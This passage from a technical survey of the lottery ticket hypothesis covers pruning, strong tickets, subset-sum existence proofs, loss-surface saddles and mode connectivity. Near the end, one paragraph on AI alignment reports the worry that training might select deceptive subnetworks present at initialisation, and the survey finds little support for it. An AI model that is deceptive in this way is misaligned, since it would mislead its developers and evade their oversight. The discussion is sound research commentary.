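None of these tests shows what a ticket preserves inside the network. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied this in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, using networks small enough to interpret. The networks learn logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each group of four variables is a clause, and the formula is true if all the variables in at least one clause are true.

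The inputs pass through a mixing layer first, so single weights are hard to interpret, but multiplying the two layers together shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original variable. After training, many neurons have a recognisable pattern of signs for some clause. A neuron that counts as evidence for the formula has four positive responses, and one that counts against it has one positive and three negative. A neuron's distance from the finished pattern is its number of wrong signs, so (+, +, −, +) is one step from four positives.

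Bebchuk and Shavit trained a network with 32 hidden neurons and kept the half of its first-layer weights whose removal they estimated would raise the loss most. For every pattern present at the end of training, they checked whether the same neuron had started with at most one sign different from it.

| | Test accuracy | Final patterns that started at most one sign away |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 77.1% | 59.4% |
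| Random mask | 73.6% | 54.6% |
| Ticket, reset to initialisation | 76.7% | 69.3% |
| Ticket, rewound to epoch 10 | 76.9% | 78.9% |

The ticket's initial near-patterns were more often in places where training would complete them than those under the random mask, but they were about as common overall. Across all neurons and clauses, 37.1% of the places in the ticket started close to a suitable pattern, compared with 37.0% under the random mask.

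A promising pattern often disappeared during training if its neuron already had many others, so starting close to a pattern was not enough. Sometimes the pattern for a clause reappeared on a different neuron after pruning and retraining. A ticket in this model therefore preserves a workable set of starting points for features rather than a fixed circuit.

The percentages alone don't prove that closeness helps, because a network whose weights move less during training would also score higher. More persuasively, Bebchuk and Shavit chose masks by closeness and early movement of the patterns, and these often did better than masks from established methods. They describe the work as a study of small networks that compute logical formulas, and nobody knows yet whether image classifiers behave the same way.

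### Can one skip the dense network?

Finding a ticket would save computation only if it didn't require training the full network first. The most direct way to try to avoid that training is to prune at initialisation. Frankle and colleagues measured how few weights each method could keep while still matching the full network's accuracy, pruning only once in every case.

| Smallest share of weights that matched | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet |
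|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 80% | 80% |
| SynFlow, before training | 41% | 21% |
| SNIP, before training | 41% | 10.7% |
| Magnitude pruning after training | 6.9% | 3.5% |

For ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method of pruning before training matched the full network's accuracy, except at sparsities where a random mask would also match it. On ImageNet, pruning ResNet-50 to a fifth of its weights with SNIP reduced its accuracy from 76.2% to 71.2%.

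A network can be pruned successfully early in training, but the weights' magnitudes don't indicate which ones to keep until much later. In ResNet-20, a mask from the end of training works well with the weights from step 1,000, but magnitude pruning during training did not produce an equally good network until step 25,000, about 40% of the way through. This fits the argument of Kumar and colleagues that a good mask must contain a lot of information about the data.

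Another approach keeps a random mask and helps the sparse network learn better signs. The *Sign-In* method replaces every weight with the product of two trainable numbers, which makes some sign changes easier. It raised the accuracy of a randomly masked ResNet-50 with 10% of its weights from 71.56% to 72.19%, closing about a fifth of the gap to AC/DC. In the model with one neuron and one input, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues proved that no continuous rewriting of the weights can turn a negative w positive, because w would have to pass through zero, where learning stops. They called the remaining gap a hard open problem.

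The question was still open in 2026, when Kuhn and colleagues described the slow iterative search as necessary. But they did reduce the computing time by up to half for Bayesian networks, which take several times as long to train as ordinary ones. They searched for tickets in ordinary networks, then moved the masks and weights into Bayesian versions for the final training run. Accuracy was comparable for ResNet and VGG but lower for ViT-tiny.

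*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* adds that even a search that took little compute might save little on modern hardware. The paper still credits the hypothesis with wider influence, for example on methods that adapt a large model by training only a few of its weights. It also quotes Frankle, who advised researchers in 2023 to work on other topics because "I just don't think its the most interesting problem out there". Frankle added that the original paper still has a lot to teach about how to do science.

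## Subnetworks that work without training

All the tickets described so far have to be trained after pruning. A strong ticket is a subnetwork of a randomly initialised network that performs well without training its weights, so m ⊙ W₀ is the finished network and only the mask depends on the data. Some later papers call Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets weak tickets by contrast.

### Learning a mask

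Zhou and colleagues found the first subnetworks that work without training when they applied masks from trained networks to the initial weights without retraining. An untrained network for classifying digits labeled about 10% of images correctly, but with an ordinary magnitude mask it reached nearly 40%. The best masks kept weights that were large after training and still had their original sign.

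They then trained the mask itself. Each weight got a trainable probability of being kept, and every training step drew a random mask from these probabilities. SGD adjusted the probabilities but not the weights. The table shows the highest test accuracy reached at any sparsity. "Signed constants" means every weight in a layer has the same magnitude, so only its sign is random.

| | Digit network | Conv-6 on CIFAR-10 |
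|---|---|---|
| Mask from a trained network, initial weights | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Mask from a trained network, signed constants | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Learned mask, initial weights | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Learned mask, signed constants, rescaled | 98.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary training of the weights | 97.7% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies a layer's surviving weights by a common factor to make up for the missing ones. With rescaling, an untrained network with a mask applied did about as well as a trained network on digits, and almost as well on CIFAR-10.

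Choosing among random values also works without deleting any connections. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection has a small set of fixed random values, and training only selects which one to use. The digit network reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### How edge-popup searches for a mask

Random sampling makes the mask search noisy, because a large network almost never uses the same mask twice. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) replaced random sampling with edge-popup, which scores every weight and uses the highest-scoring k% in each layer.

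The difficulty is computing a gradient for the scores. A tiny change in a score normally leaves the selection unchanged, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup therefore computes the gradient as if the score itself multiplied the weight. For a weight w that carries the output Z of one neuron into another neuron, the update is

new score = old score − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

where α is the learning rate, L is the loss and I is the receiving neuron's total input. A score rises if its weight would push that input in the direction that lowers the loss. Unselected weights get updates too, so they can enter the subnetwork later.

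Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights and uses the two with the highest scores. Every incoming signal is 1, and α is 0.1. The gradient ∂L/∂I is −1, so raising the neuron's input I would lower the loss.

| Weight (fixed) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Change | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| New score | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

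The third weight overtakes the second, and the neuron's input rises from 0.2 to 1.3. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the change in input is small.

Their best-known result is on ImageNet, where they kept 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50.

| | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
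| Random Wide ResNet-50 with mask, signed constants | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Random Wide ResNet-50 with mask, normally distributed weights | 20.6 million | 67.95% |
| Trained Wide ResNet-50, all weights | 69 million | 78.1% |

The subnetwork matches a trained network of about its own size, but not the trained version of the network it came from. Even this match requires the weights to be signed constants. With ordinary random weights, the subnetwork scores more than five points below ResNet-34.

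On CIFAR-10, the best subnetworks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, perhaps because the number of possible masks is greatest at 50%. Strong tickets found this way are therefore much less sparse than most winning tickets. Accuracy rose with width even when the subnetwork's size stayed the same, and an untrained subnetwork with half the weights of a sufficiently wide random Conv-6 did as well as the whole network after training.

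### The existence theorems

Ramanujan and colleagues offered a rough argument for why strong tickets exist. If a random subnetwork has probability q of being good enough and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows. The argument treats overlapping subnetworks as independent and doesn't establish how large the network has to be.

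Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first rigorous bound. Their target is any fully connected ReLU network F with l layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs. No layer of F may lengthen a vector, and no weight may exceed 1/√(number of inputs to its layer). The random network G has 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. If G's width is at least a certain polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask turns G into a network G̃ for which

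|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1.

G̃ also has about as many weights as F, up to a constant factor.

The polynomial bound is far too large to explain the experiments. Two papers from the same year reduced it to a logarithmic one. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, compared the bounds for a target with 10 layers of 100 neurons, with ε and δ both at 0.01. The polynomial bound requires 2 × 10¹⁵ random neurons per target weight, and theirs requires 630. Without a limit on how much each layer can lengthen a vector, their figure rises to 2,450. However, they draw the random weights from an unusual distribution, with density proportional to 1/|w|, which produces many very small values.

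Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, proved a tighter bound for uniformly distributed weights. Their G also has 2l layers. Between each pair of target layers with d₁ and d₂ neurons, it needs an extra layer of width

C d₁ log(d₁d₂l / min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant whose value they do not give. For the 100-neuron target above, the width is about 1,600C per extra layer, using natural logarithms. Orseau and colleagues' 630 neurons per weight come to 6.3 million for a layer of 10,000 weights. The theorem by Pensia and colleagues also covers all targets at once, so a single random network very probably contains an approximation of every network of the given shape whose layers do not lengthen vectors. Normally distributed weights work too, with a different constant.

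### Why a few random numbers are enough

Suppose we want a connection with weight 0.43 and have five random numbers: 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.57 and 0.18. The closest single number, 0.62, is off by 0.19, but 0.81 − 0.57 + 0.18 = 0.42, which is off by only 0.01. Five numbers have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and with these five, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.09 of some subset's sum.

The advantage grows quickly with precision. A uniform random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of our target, so finding one takes about 100 draws on average, and an error ten times smaller takes about 1,000. Subsets do much better because every extra number doubles how many there are. The mathematician George Lueker proved in 1998 that if

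n ≥ C log(2 / min(ε, δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, n uniform random numbers have a subset sum within ε of every target between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof is difficult because the sums share terms and are not independent, yet they must leave no large gap anywhere.

To use this in a network, we need random neurons whose contributions add up. A ReLU neuron with input weight u and output weight v contributes v × ReLU(ux). If u and x are both positive, this is (uv)x, so the products uv are the numbers to be summed. Five neurons can supply the numbers above:

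| Input weight u | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight v | 0.775 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.95 | 0.6 |
| Product uv | 0.62 | −0.35 | 0.81 | −0.57 | 0.18 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The masked network outputs 0.42x for positive x. These neurons output zero for negative x, so a second group with negative input weights must produce the output there. Together, the two groups imitate a single connection of the target. This is why the random network needs two layers for each target layer.

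Pensia and colleagues then build up to a whole network:

1. A target neuron with d inputs needs one such pair of groups per input. The d errors add up, so each weight has to be more precise, which costs only a logarithm.
2. The other neurons in the same target layer reuse the same hidden neurons. Each has its own output weights, and so its own products to choose from. The width therefore grows with d instead of d².
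3. Stacking the layers gives the full network. Since no layer lengthens vectors, later layers do not magnify earlier errors.

Orseau and colleagues use a similar idea but choose the pieces more deliberately, in a way that resembles writing a weight in binary, as in 0.43 ≈ 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/64. They draw the random weights from an unusual distribution that makes pieces of every size about equally easy to find.

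The subset-sum construction, whose overhead is logarithmic, starts from a smaller random network than Malach and colleagues' construction but leaves a larger ticket. Malach and colleagues' ticket uses two neurons per target weight, so it is about as small as the target network. A subset sum keeps several random weights for each target weight, so its ticket is larger than the target. Pensia and colleagues tested this on a digit-classification network with 397,000 weights, with about 21 random numbers available for each weight. The approximation used 3.7 million numbers, more than nine per weight, and kept the target's accuracy of 97.19%.

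They also show that the random network cannot be much smaller. A network with N weights has 2^N masks. There are roughly (1/ε)^(d²) ways to set d² target weights to within ε, and each needs its own mask, so N must be at least about d² log₂(1/ε). At a precision of 0.01, this is about 6.6 random weights per target weight. For networks of fixed depth, the bound matches their theorem up to logarithmic factors in the width. It applies to random networks that must be able to approximate any target, so a particularly simple target might need fewer weights.

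### Other architectures

Later proofs mostly adapt the two-layers-for-one construction. Other researchers extended the logarithmic bound to convolutional networks. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) covers structured pruning, which removes units larger than single weights, and its bound is again polynomial. Requiring structure can severely limit what pruning achieves. Malach and colleagues prove that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than training only its output weights, a method that cannot efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron.

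Transformers posed a different problem because their attention layers compare pairs of inputs. Each layer multiplies one input by a query matrix and another by a key matrix, then takes the inner product of the results. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, observed that only the product of the two matrices matters. Two random matrices can therefore approximate one target matrix. The same holds for the value and output matrices, so attention needs no extra layers. For inputs of dimension d and H attention heads, the random layer needs a hidden dimension of order d log(Hd^(3/2)) at fixed precision.

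The proof requires bounded inputs, target matrices that do not lengthen vectors, and query and key weights drawn from a range that widens with the hidden dimension. It extends to whole transformers only if they have no normalisation layers, but practical transformers have them. In synthetic experiments, Otsuka and colleagues found that the error fell exponentially as the hidden dimension grew and did not increase sharply with longer inputs.

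Lueker's subset-sum theorem assumes continuous values, but weights on real hardware can take only a limited set of values. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) proves a discrete version of Lueker's theorem and uses it to extend the strong lottery ticket theorem to quantised networks.

In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Gambling*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) prove that certain networks for graph data contain sparse subnetworks that can tell apart the same graphs as a standard test. Although this result has "strong" in its name, it is not about untrained accuracy, and the subnetworks still need training to classify the graphs.

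### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not mention gradient descent. Martinelli and colleagues object to calling this a strong version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, since it "no longer addresses training at all". A mask that makes random weights imitate a trained network need not make them a good starting point for further training, and a good starting point need not perform well untrained. So the theorems cannot explain why sparse networks are hard to train, or why rewinding helps. (The next section considers whether they help to explain why large networks train well.)

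They also don't provide a practical way to find the mask. The subset-sum construction starts from the target's weights, so someone has to train the target first. Even then, solving the subset-sum problems for the digit network took Pensia and colleagues 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Malach and colleagues point out that an efficient method guaranteed to find the best mask would also solve the general problem of learning two-layer networks, which is believed to be intractable. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training often succeeds despite facing the same worst case.

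In practice, researchers find masks by running gradient descent on the large network. Edge-popup trained 69 million scores for 100 epochs to match a network with 21.8 million weights, so it did not avoid the computation that dense training requires. *Double-Scoring* (2026) takes the existence of strong tickets as settled and addresses the open problem of finding them. Its modified edge-popup finds them reliably with essentially the same compute as standard training, and the resulting subnetworks also seem competitive with weak tickets once trained.

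Better searches can find much sparser masks. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, gave each weight a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, and penalised the expected number of open gates. A random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 9.5% of its weights, while edge-popup needed 50% to match it. But a trained ResNet-20 reaches about 92% with only 274,000 weights. Swin-T, a small image Transformer, reached 80% with half of its random weights, compared with 87.26% when fully trained.

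The weakness of the search may also explain why edge-popup depends so much on how the weights are drawn. The theorem by Pensia and colleagues covers both uniform and normal distributions, yet Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply with one standard uniform distribution. Good masks could exist for both kinds of distribution but be harder to find for one. The theorem's constants are unknown, so these networks could also be too small for it to apply.

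One reply to these objections is that the theorems are about expressiveness, not training. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, and masks can imitate any neural network, so pruning alone can approximate any such function too. A mask stores one bit per random weight, and the lower bound shows that for shallow networks the subset-sum construction uses those bits almost as efficiently as possible. Orseau and colleagues conclude that "Pruning is as hard as learning", because choosing the mask amounts to choosing the function.

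Such subnetworks can be used for compression. A random network can be rebuilt from its random seed, so only the mask needs storing. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compresses an image by fitting a mask to it, along with a small trained network and some extra values. Each mask entry takes at most one bit, compared with more than 13 for a typical stored weight. The method compressed images better than VTM, a leading conventional codec. Wu and colleagues note that the theory gives no precise guidance on how large the random network should be.

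## Do large networks train well because they contain winning tickets?

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that dense networks are easier to train than sparse ones because they contain more candidate winning tickets. The existence theorems for untrained subnetworks can't confirm or refute this because they don't involve gradient descent. The evidence has to come from how networks of different sizes train.

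### The case for a lottery

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule based on how many of their neighbours are alive. A very small ReLU network with weights set by hand can compute one step of the game exactly, but training rarely finds such weights. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) recounts experiments by Springer and Kenyon in which only 3 of 64 minimal networks learned the rule. The success rate passed 50% only when the networks were three times the minimal size. The minimal networks had enough neurons for the task, so they probably failed because of bad initial weights, and a larger network seems to have more chances of good ones.

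Theory supports the idea in at least one special case. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of waves of many frequencies, and training leaves it with only one frequency. The frequencies within a neuron grow almost independently of one another, and the paper proves that the random initialisation determines which one dominates. However, the tickets in this case are frequencies inside a single neuron, not subnetworks.

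To explain why large networks in general train well, the lottery argument needs three premises, which Martinelli and colleagues separate:

- **Sufficiency:** if a subnetwork would succeed when trained alone, any larger network that contains it will succeed too.
- **Independence:** whether one subnetwork succeeds has no bearing on whether another does.
- **Number:** the number of candidate subnetworks grows combinatorially with width.

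Together they give a prediction. Suppose each of N subnetworks fails with probability p₀ when trained alone. By sufficiency, the full network can fail only if all N of them would, and by independence, the probability of that is p₀ multiplied by itself N times:

P(full network fails) ≤ p₀ᴺ

Suppose a task needs four hidden neurons. A layer of m neurons contains N = m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24 groups of four. That is 1 group at width 4, 5 at width 5 and 35 at width 7, so failure should quickly become very rare as the layer widens.

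### A winning ticket can lose in a larger network

Martinelli and colleagues tested sufficiency on a task that needs exactly four ReLU neurons. They used a fixed four-neuron network, the teacher, to label 30,000 random points in the plane, then trained 100 four-neuron students to imitate it. Their solver was precise enough to distinguish a true minimum from a long flat stretch of the loss. Seven students reached essentially zero loss, so their initial weights were winning tickets.

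They then added one randomly initialised neuron to each winning start, using 30 different draws, and trained again. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded, so containing a winning ticket was not enough to guarantee success. The winning starts still seem to have helped a lot, since random four-neuron starts had succeeded only 7% of the time.

An extra neuron can disrupt the winning ticket's training because it changes the error that the other neurons are trained to correct. Suppose the target output is 1 and the ticket alone produces 0.4. Its error is −0.6, so training pushes its output up. If the new neuron adds 0.9, the total is 1.3, the error becomes +0.3, and training pushes the ticket's output down.

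In the second test, Martinelli and colleagues used iterative pruning to find tickets in a Conv-6 network trained on CIFAR-10, then restored some of the pruned connections. They chose the restored connections' starting weights so that the ticket's first gradient would point as nearly as possible in the opposite direction to its gradient when trained alone. They then trained the enlarged networks normally. These networks were less accurate than the tickets alone at all but the sparsest levels, where the extra capacity may have made up for the interference.

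In a control experiment, the restored connections got ordinary random weights, and these networks did at least as well as the tickets. The conjecture is about networks with random weights, and nobody initialises a network to oppose one of its own subnetworks, so for Conv-6 this control is more relevant than the adversarial test. It gives no reason to doubt sufficiency. Martinelli and colleagues correctly argue that one counterexample is enough to refute sufficiency as a general rule, but the four-neuron experiment is stronger evidence against the premise because the added neurons were random.

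These results also help explain how the lottery ticket hypothesis can be true while the conjecture is false. Iterative pruning removes weights that ended training close to zero, so it selects a subnetwork after the rest of the network has become unimportant, which is not guaranteed at initialisation.

### Failure rates fall too slowly

Even without experiments, it is doubtful that a network's subnetworks are independent. In a layer of five neurons, any two different groups of four share three neurons and their starting weights. Groups with no neurons in common still affect each other's gradients because they contribute to the same output.

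Martinelli and colleagues measured the consequences on a second four-neuron task by training 4,000 students from random starts at each width from 4 to 7. The failure rate fell with width, but far more slowly than p₀ᴺ. Since the formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at least one of its premises must be wrong. The count of subnetworks is simple arithmetic, so sufficiency, independence or both must be false.

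One reply is to count tickets less literally, and Martinelli and colleagues worked out two ways to do this themselves. One counts only groups that share no neurons, which gives a limit of about p₀^(m/4). The other treats each neuron as a ticket. If each neuron has probability s of finding one of the four features it could learn, then s⁴ = 1 − p₀, and the network succeeds when at least four neurons do. The table shows how much the formulas differ at the 93% failure rate from the first task.

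| Predicted limit on the failure rate | Width 4 | Width 5 | Width 6 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group of four neurons is a ticket | 93% | 70% | 34% | 8% |
| Every neuron is a ticket | 93% | 79% | 63% | 47% |
| Only groups with no shared neurons are tickets | 93% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

The prediction becomes far more extreme if we count subsets of connections, as Frankle and Carbin's definition of a ticket would suggest. At width 5, there are already 455 subsets of the right size, and the upper limit on the probability of failure is below one in a hundred trillion.

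On the second task, the measured failure rates lay between the predictions of the two less literal counts. A lottery effect therefore remains possible, but a much weaker one. If only separate groups count, doubling the width from four to eight adds only one ticket, and the conjecture loses the rapid growth in the number of subnetworks that made it attractive. Both formulas still assume independence, and neither matches the data exactly.

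### Turning minima into saddle points

Martinelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the shape of the loss surface. A narrow network can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. Adding a neuron creates new directions for the weights to move in, and the loss may fall along some of them, which the paper calls escape dimensions. If it does, the old minimum becomes a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

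For example, let each neuron square its weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU, and let the target be x₁² + x₂² on the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A single neuron does best with input weights (1, 0) and output weight 5/3, which gives the function (5/3)x₁² and a total squared error of 1.67. This is a local minimum. Tilting the input weights to (1, ½) raises the error to 6.35.

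Now replace the neuron with two copies, each with output weight 5/6. The network computes the same function as before, but the copies can tilt in opposite directions, to (1, ½) and (1, −½). The output becomes

(5/6)(x₁ + ½x₂)² + (5/6)(x₁ − ½x₂)² = (5/3)(x₁² + ¼x₂²)

and the error falls to 0.80. If the copies keep tilting until they reach (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their output weights shrink to ½, the network computes the target exactly.

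The general result is due to Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*. They consider networks with one hidden layer of smooth neurons and one output. Take a minimum of the smaller network and split a neuron with output weight a into two copies with output weights λa and (1 − λ)a. The gradient is still zero for every λ, so a single minimum becomes a whole line of critical points. If the copies' input weights then move apart by a small vector δ while their weighted average stays fixed, the loss changes by about

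½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀAδ, where A = a Σ ℓ′ φ″(w·x) xxᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, w is the original neuron's input weights, ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, and φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. There are two main cases:

- If δᵀAδ is positive for some directions δ and negative for others, every point on the line is a saddle.
- If it has the same sign in all directions, part of the line consists of saddles and the rest are still local minima.

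So the common summary that "minima become saddles" is too strong. In the example above, the copies could have had output weights of 10/3 and −5/3, which also add up to 5/3. Moving the copies apart would then have raised the error. Fukumizu and Amari suggest that if a network settles among the minima on the line, noise in training will make it drift randomly along the line until it reaches the saddles and escapes. This could explain why the loss often stays level for a long time and then suddenly drops.

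Martinelli and colleagues show the effect in a trained network. A three-neuron student of a four-neuron teacher got stuck at a loss of about 10⁻⁴. They went back to its initial weights, split one neuron into two nearly identical copies and trained again. The wider student slowed down near the same loss, then the copies separated and the network recovered the teacher's weights. In another example, a network widened from four neurons to five also escaped, but only to a different local minimum.

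### Counting saddles and solutions

Splitting creates many saddles, so it isn't obvious that a wider network should be easier to train. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, counted the flat sets of saddles that a wider network inherits from narrower ones and compared them with the flat sets of perfect solutions. For a task that needs four neurons, taking one critical point from each narrower network, their formulas give these numbers:

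| Width | Inherited sets of saddles | Sets of perfect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 24 |
| 5 | 181 | 360 |
| 8 | 6,051 | 287,784 |

Perfect solutions multiply faster because extra neurons can cancel one another there, whatever their input weights. At a saddle, the same trick generally doesn't keep the gradient at zero. (These sets of solutions are also connected to one another, which matters for mode connectivity.)

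The counts fit the general trend but don't give the probability of success. At width 5, solutions already outnumber saddles two to one, but when Şimşek and colleagues trained five-neuron students of a four-neuron teacher from 50 random starts, only some found a perfect solution. Students with 45 neurons found one consistently. Success depends on how many starting points lead to each set, and nobody knows how to derive that from the counts. The counts also leave out any critical points that don't come from narrower networks.

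In an experiment closer to practice, Martinelli and colleagues trained 50 student networks at each width to imitate a 30-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. Slightly oversized students fell into two clusters, a rare one with low loss and a common one with higher loss. As width increased, more students reached the low-loss cluster, but the other cluster's loss also gradually fell. A lottery would explain why more students reached the low-loss cluster, but not why the rest improved. Escape dimensions explain that improvement, because a wider network can leave a bad minimum for a better one without reaching the best.

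The theory is still an incomplete account of real networks, though. Later work extends the splitting results to deeper networks, but a saddle can still be so flat that training takes a very long time to leave it. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that in networks whose neurons square their inputs, as in the example above, extra width only moderately speeds up the escape from the first plateau. The escape time depends mainly on the difficulty of the task. The theory also concerns training loss and doesn't explain why large networks do well on new data.

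Most importantly, it doesn't predict how the failure rate depends on width, which is the test the lottery argument failed. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner describe *Lottery Tickets are Misleading!* (2026) as an opinion piece about which metaphor to use. The experiments are good evidence against a literal lottery, but they don't establish that escape dimensions are the main reason large networks train well.

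### Races between neurons

Another line of work keeps the idea that luck at initialisation matters, but applies it to neurons instead of subnetworks. It builds on the "neural race reduction", which treats a ReLU network as a set of linear networks that different inputs switch on. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analyses networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, groups of neurons turn towards shared target directions, which depend on the average inputs of each class. A neuron's size a, the length of its input weight vector times the length of its output weight vector, then grows as

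a(t) ∝ exp(η g cos(θ) t)

where η is the learning rate, θ is the angle between the neuron's input weights and its target direction, and g measures how strongly the remaining errors pull in that direction. A small advantage therefore grows quickly. If ηgt is 10, a neuron with cos θ = 0.9 has grown e³ ≈ 20 times as much as one with cos θ = 0.6. Once the leading neurons have reduced the errors, g shrinks and growth slows for the whole group, so the others don't catch up. Magnitude pruning can then remove them.

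Pinson tested this on 200 greyscale CIFAR-10 images with 250 neurons and very small initial weights. The angles at initialisation largely predicted which neurons would end up biggest. With initial weights of ordinary size, or with 2,000 images, the exponential pattern was less clear, though the angles were still informative. The derivation also assumes that the set of inputs that activates a neuron stays fixed while the neurons grow, which is only approximately true.

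Other studies disagree about how neurons compete. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), all neurons grow at the same rate and differ only in the head start their initial alignment gives them. A neuron's relative size is proportional to the square of that head start. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes neurons growing in sequence. One neuron grows until it fits the data it responds to, and the unused neurons then turn towards the data that is left, so a neuron that is unused at first can still grow later.

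This work supports part of the conjecture, since training does amplify neurons that happen to start well. It also contradicts the independence premise, because the winners hold back the others by removing the error they would have learned from. It mostly explains which neurons become important in a network that succeeds, and explains less about why a narrower network would have failed.

The same limitation applies to a model in Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025). It uses restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn the probability distribution of their data through a layer of hidden units. When a student network had more hidden units than it needed to learn a teacher network's weights, only some of them became correlated with the teacher's units. Thériault proposes this as a toy model of lottery tickets.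 But when the teacher's weights were uncorrelated, the student's performance didn't depend on its number of hidden units. The model therefore shows how a large network can use only a small part of itself, but it doesn't show any benefit from being large. In a related type of network, Thériault found that the weights learned by small models are saddle points of larger ones, and used this to speed up training considerably. This result fits better with escape dimensions than with winning tickets.

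### Tickets in the discussion of AI alignment

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, have drawn on the conjecture. Flint (2021), in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describes a network as an ensemble of sparse subnetworks from which training selects the trainable ones. Flint also reports Abram Demski's worry that if training only selects among candidates that exist from the start, some of them might be deceptive, and a deceptive candidate that scores well would be as likely to be selected as any other. johnswentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, doubts that a random network contains even one neuron that reliably detects dogs, and notes that pruning changes what the remaining neurons compute. He instead takes the tickets to be all the functions that a linear approximation around the initial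 weights can produce. One commenter objected that this can't explain how networks learn new features, because individual neurons don't change in that approximation. Another, Daniel Filan, pointed out that Frankle and Carbin had not shown that SGD finds a ticket within the full network. Demski's worry depends on training being mainly selection, and the evidence on subnetworks gives little support for that.

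## Low-loss curves between independently trained networks

A low-loss curve may connect two separately trained networks even when the loss is high on the straight line between them. Researchers long thought of such networks as lying in separate valleys of the loss surface. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, give two reasons for this view: even simple networks can have a huge number of local minima, and the loss is high on the straight line between two solutions.

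Earlier searches had found such routes only in easy cases. Freeman and Bruna joined small networks with chains of straight segments, but on CIFAR-10 their search struggled to reach even 80% accuracy. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues found paths between much better classifiers along which loss and error hardly rose. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) independently reported the same result using a different method. *Model Merging* (2026) concludes from the two results that many apparent minima are not isolated in practice.

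### Training the bend in a curve

Garipov and colleagues fix the two ends of a curve and train its shape:

1. Train two networks from different random initialisations, and keep their weights W₁ and W₂ fixed from then on.
2. Add a third point θ, which is also a full set of weights. It can start at the midpoint of the line.
3. Pick a random position t between 0 and 1, and build the network at that position on the curve.
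4. Compute this network's loss gradient on a batch of data, and move θ so as to lower the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops falling.

For a quadratic Bezier curve, the network at position t has the weights

(1 − t)²W₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²W₂

The curve bends towards θ without reaching it. The other shape they tried is a chain of two straight segments that meet at θ.

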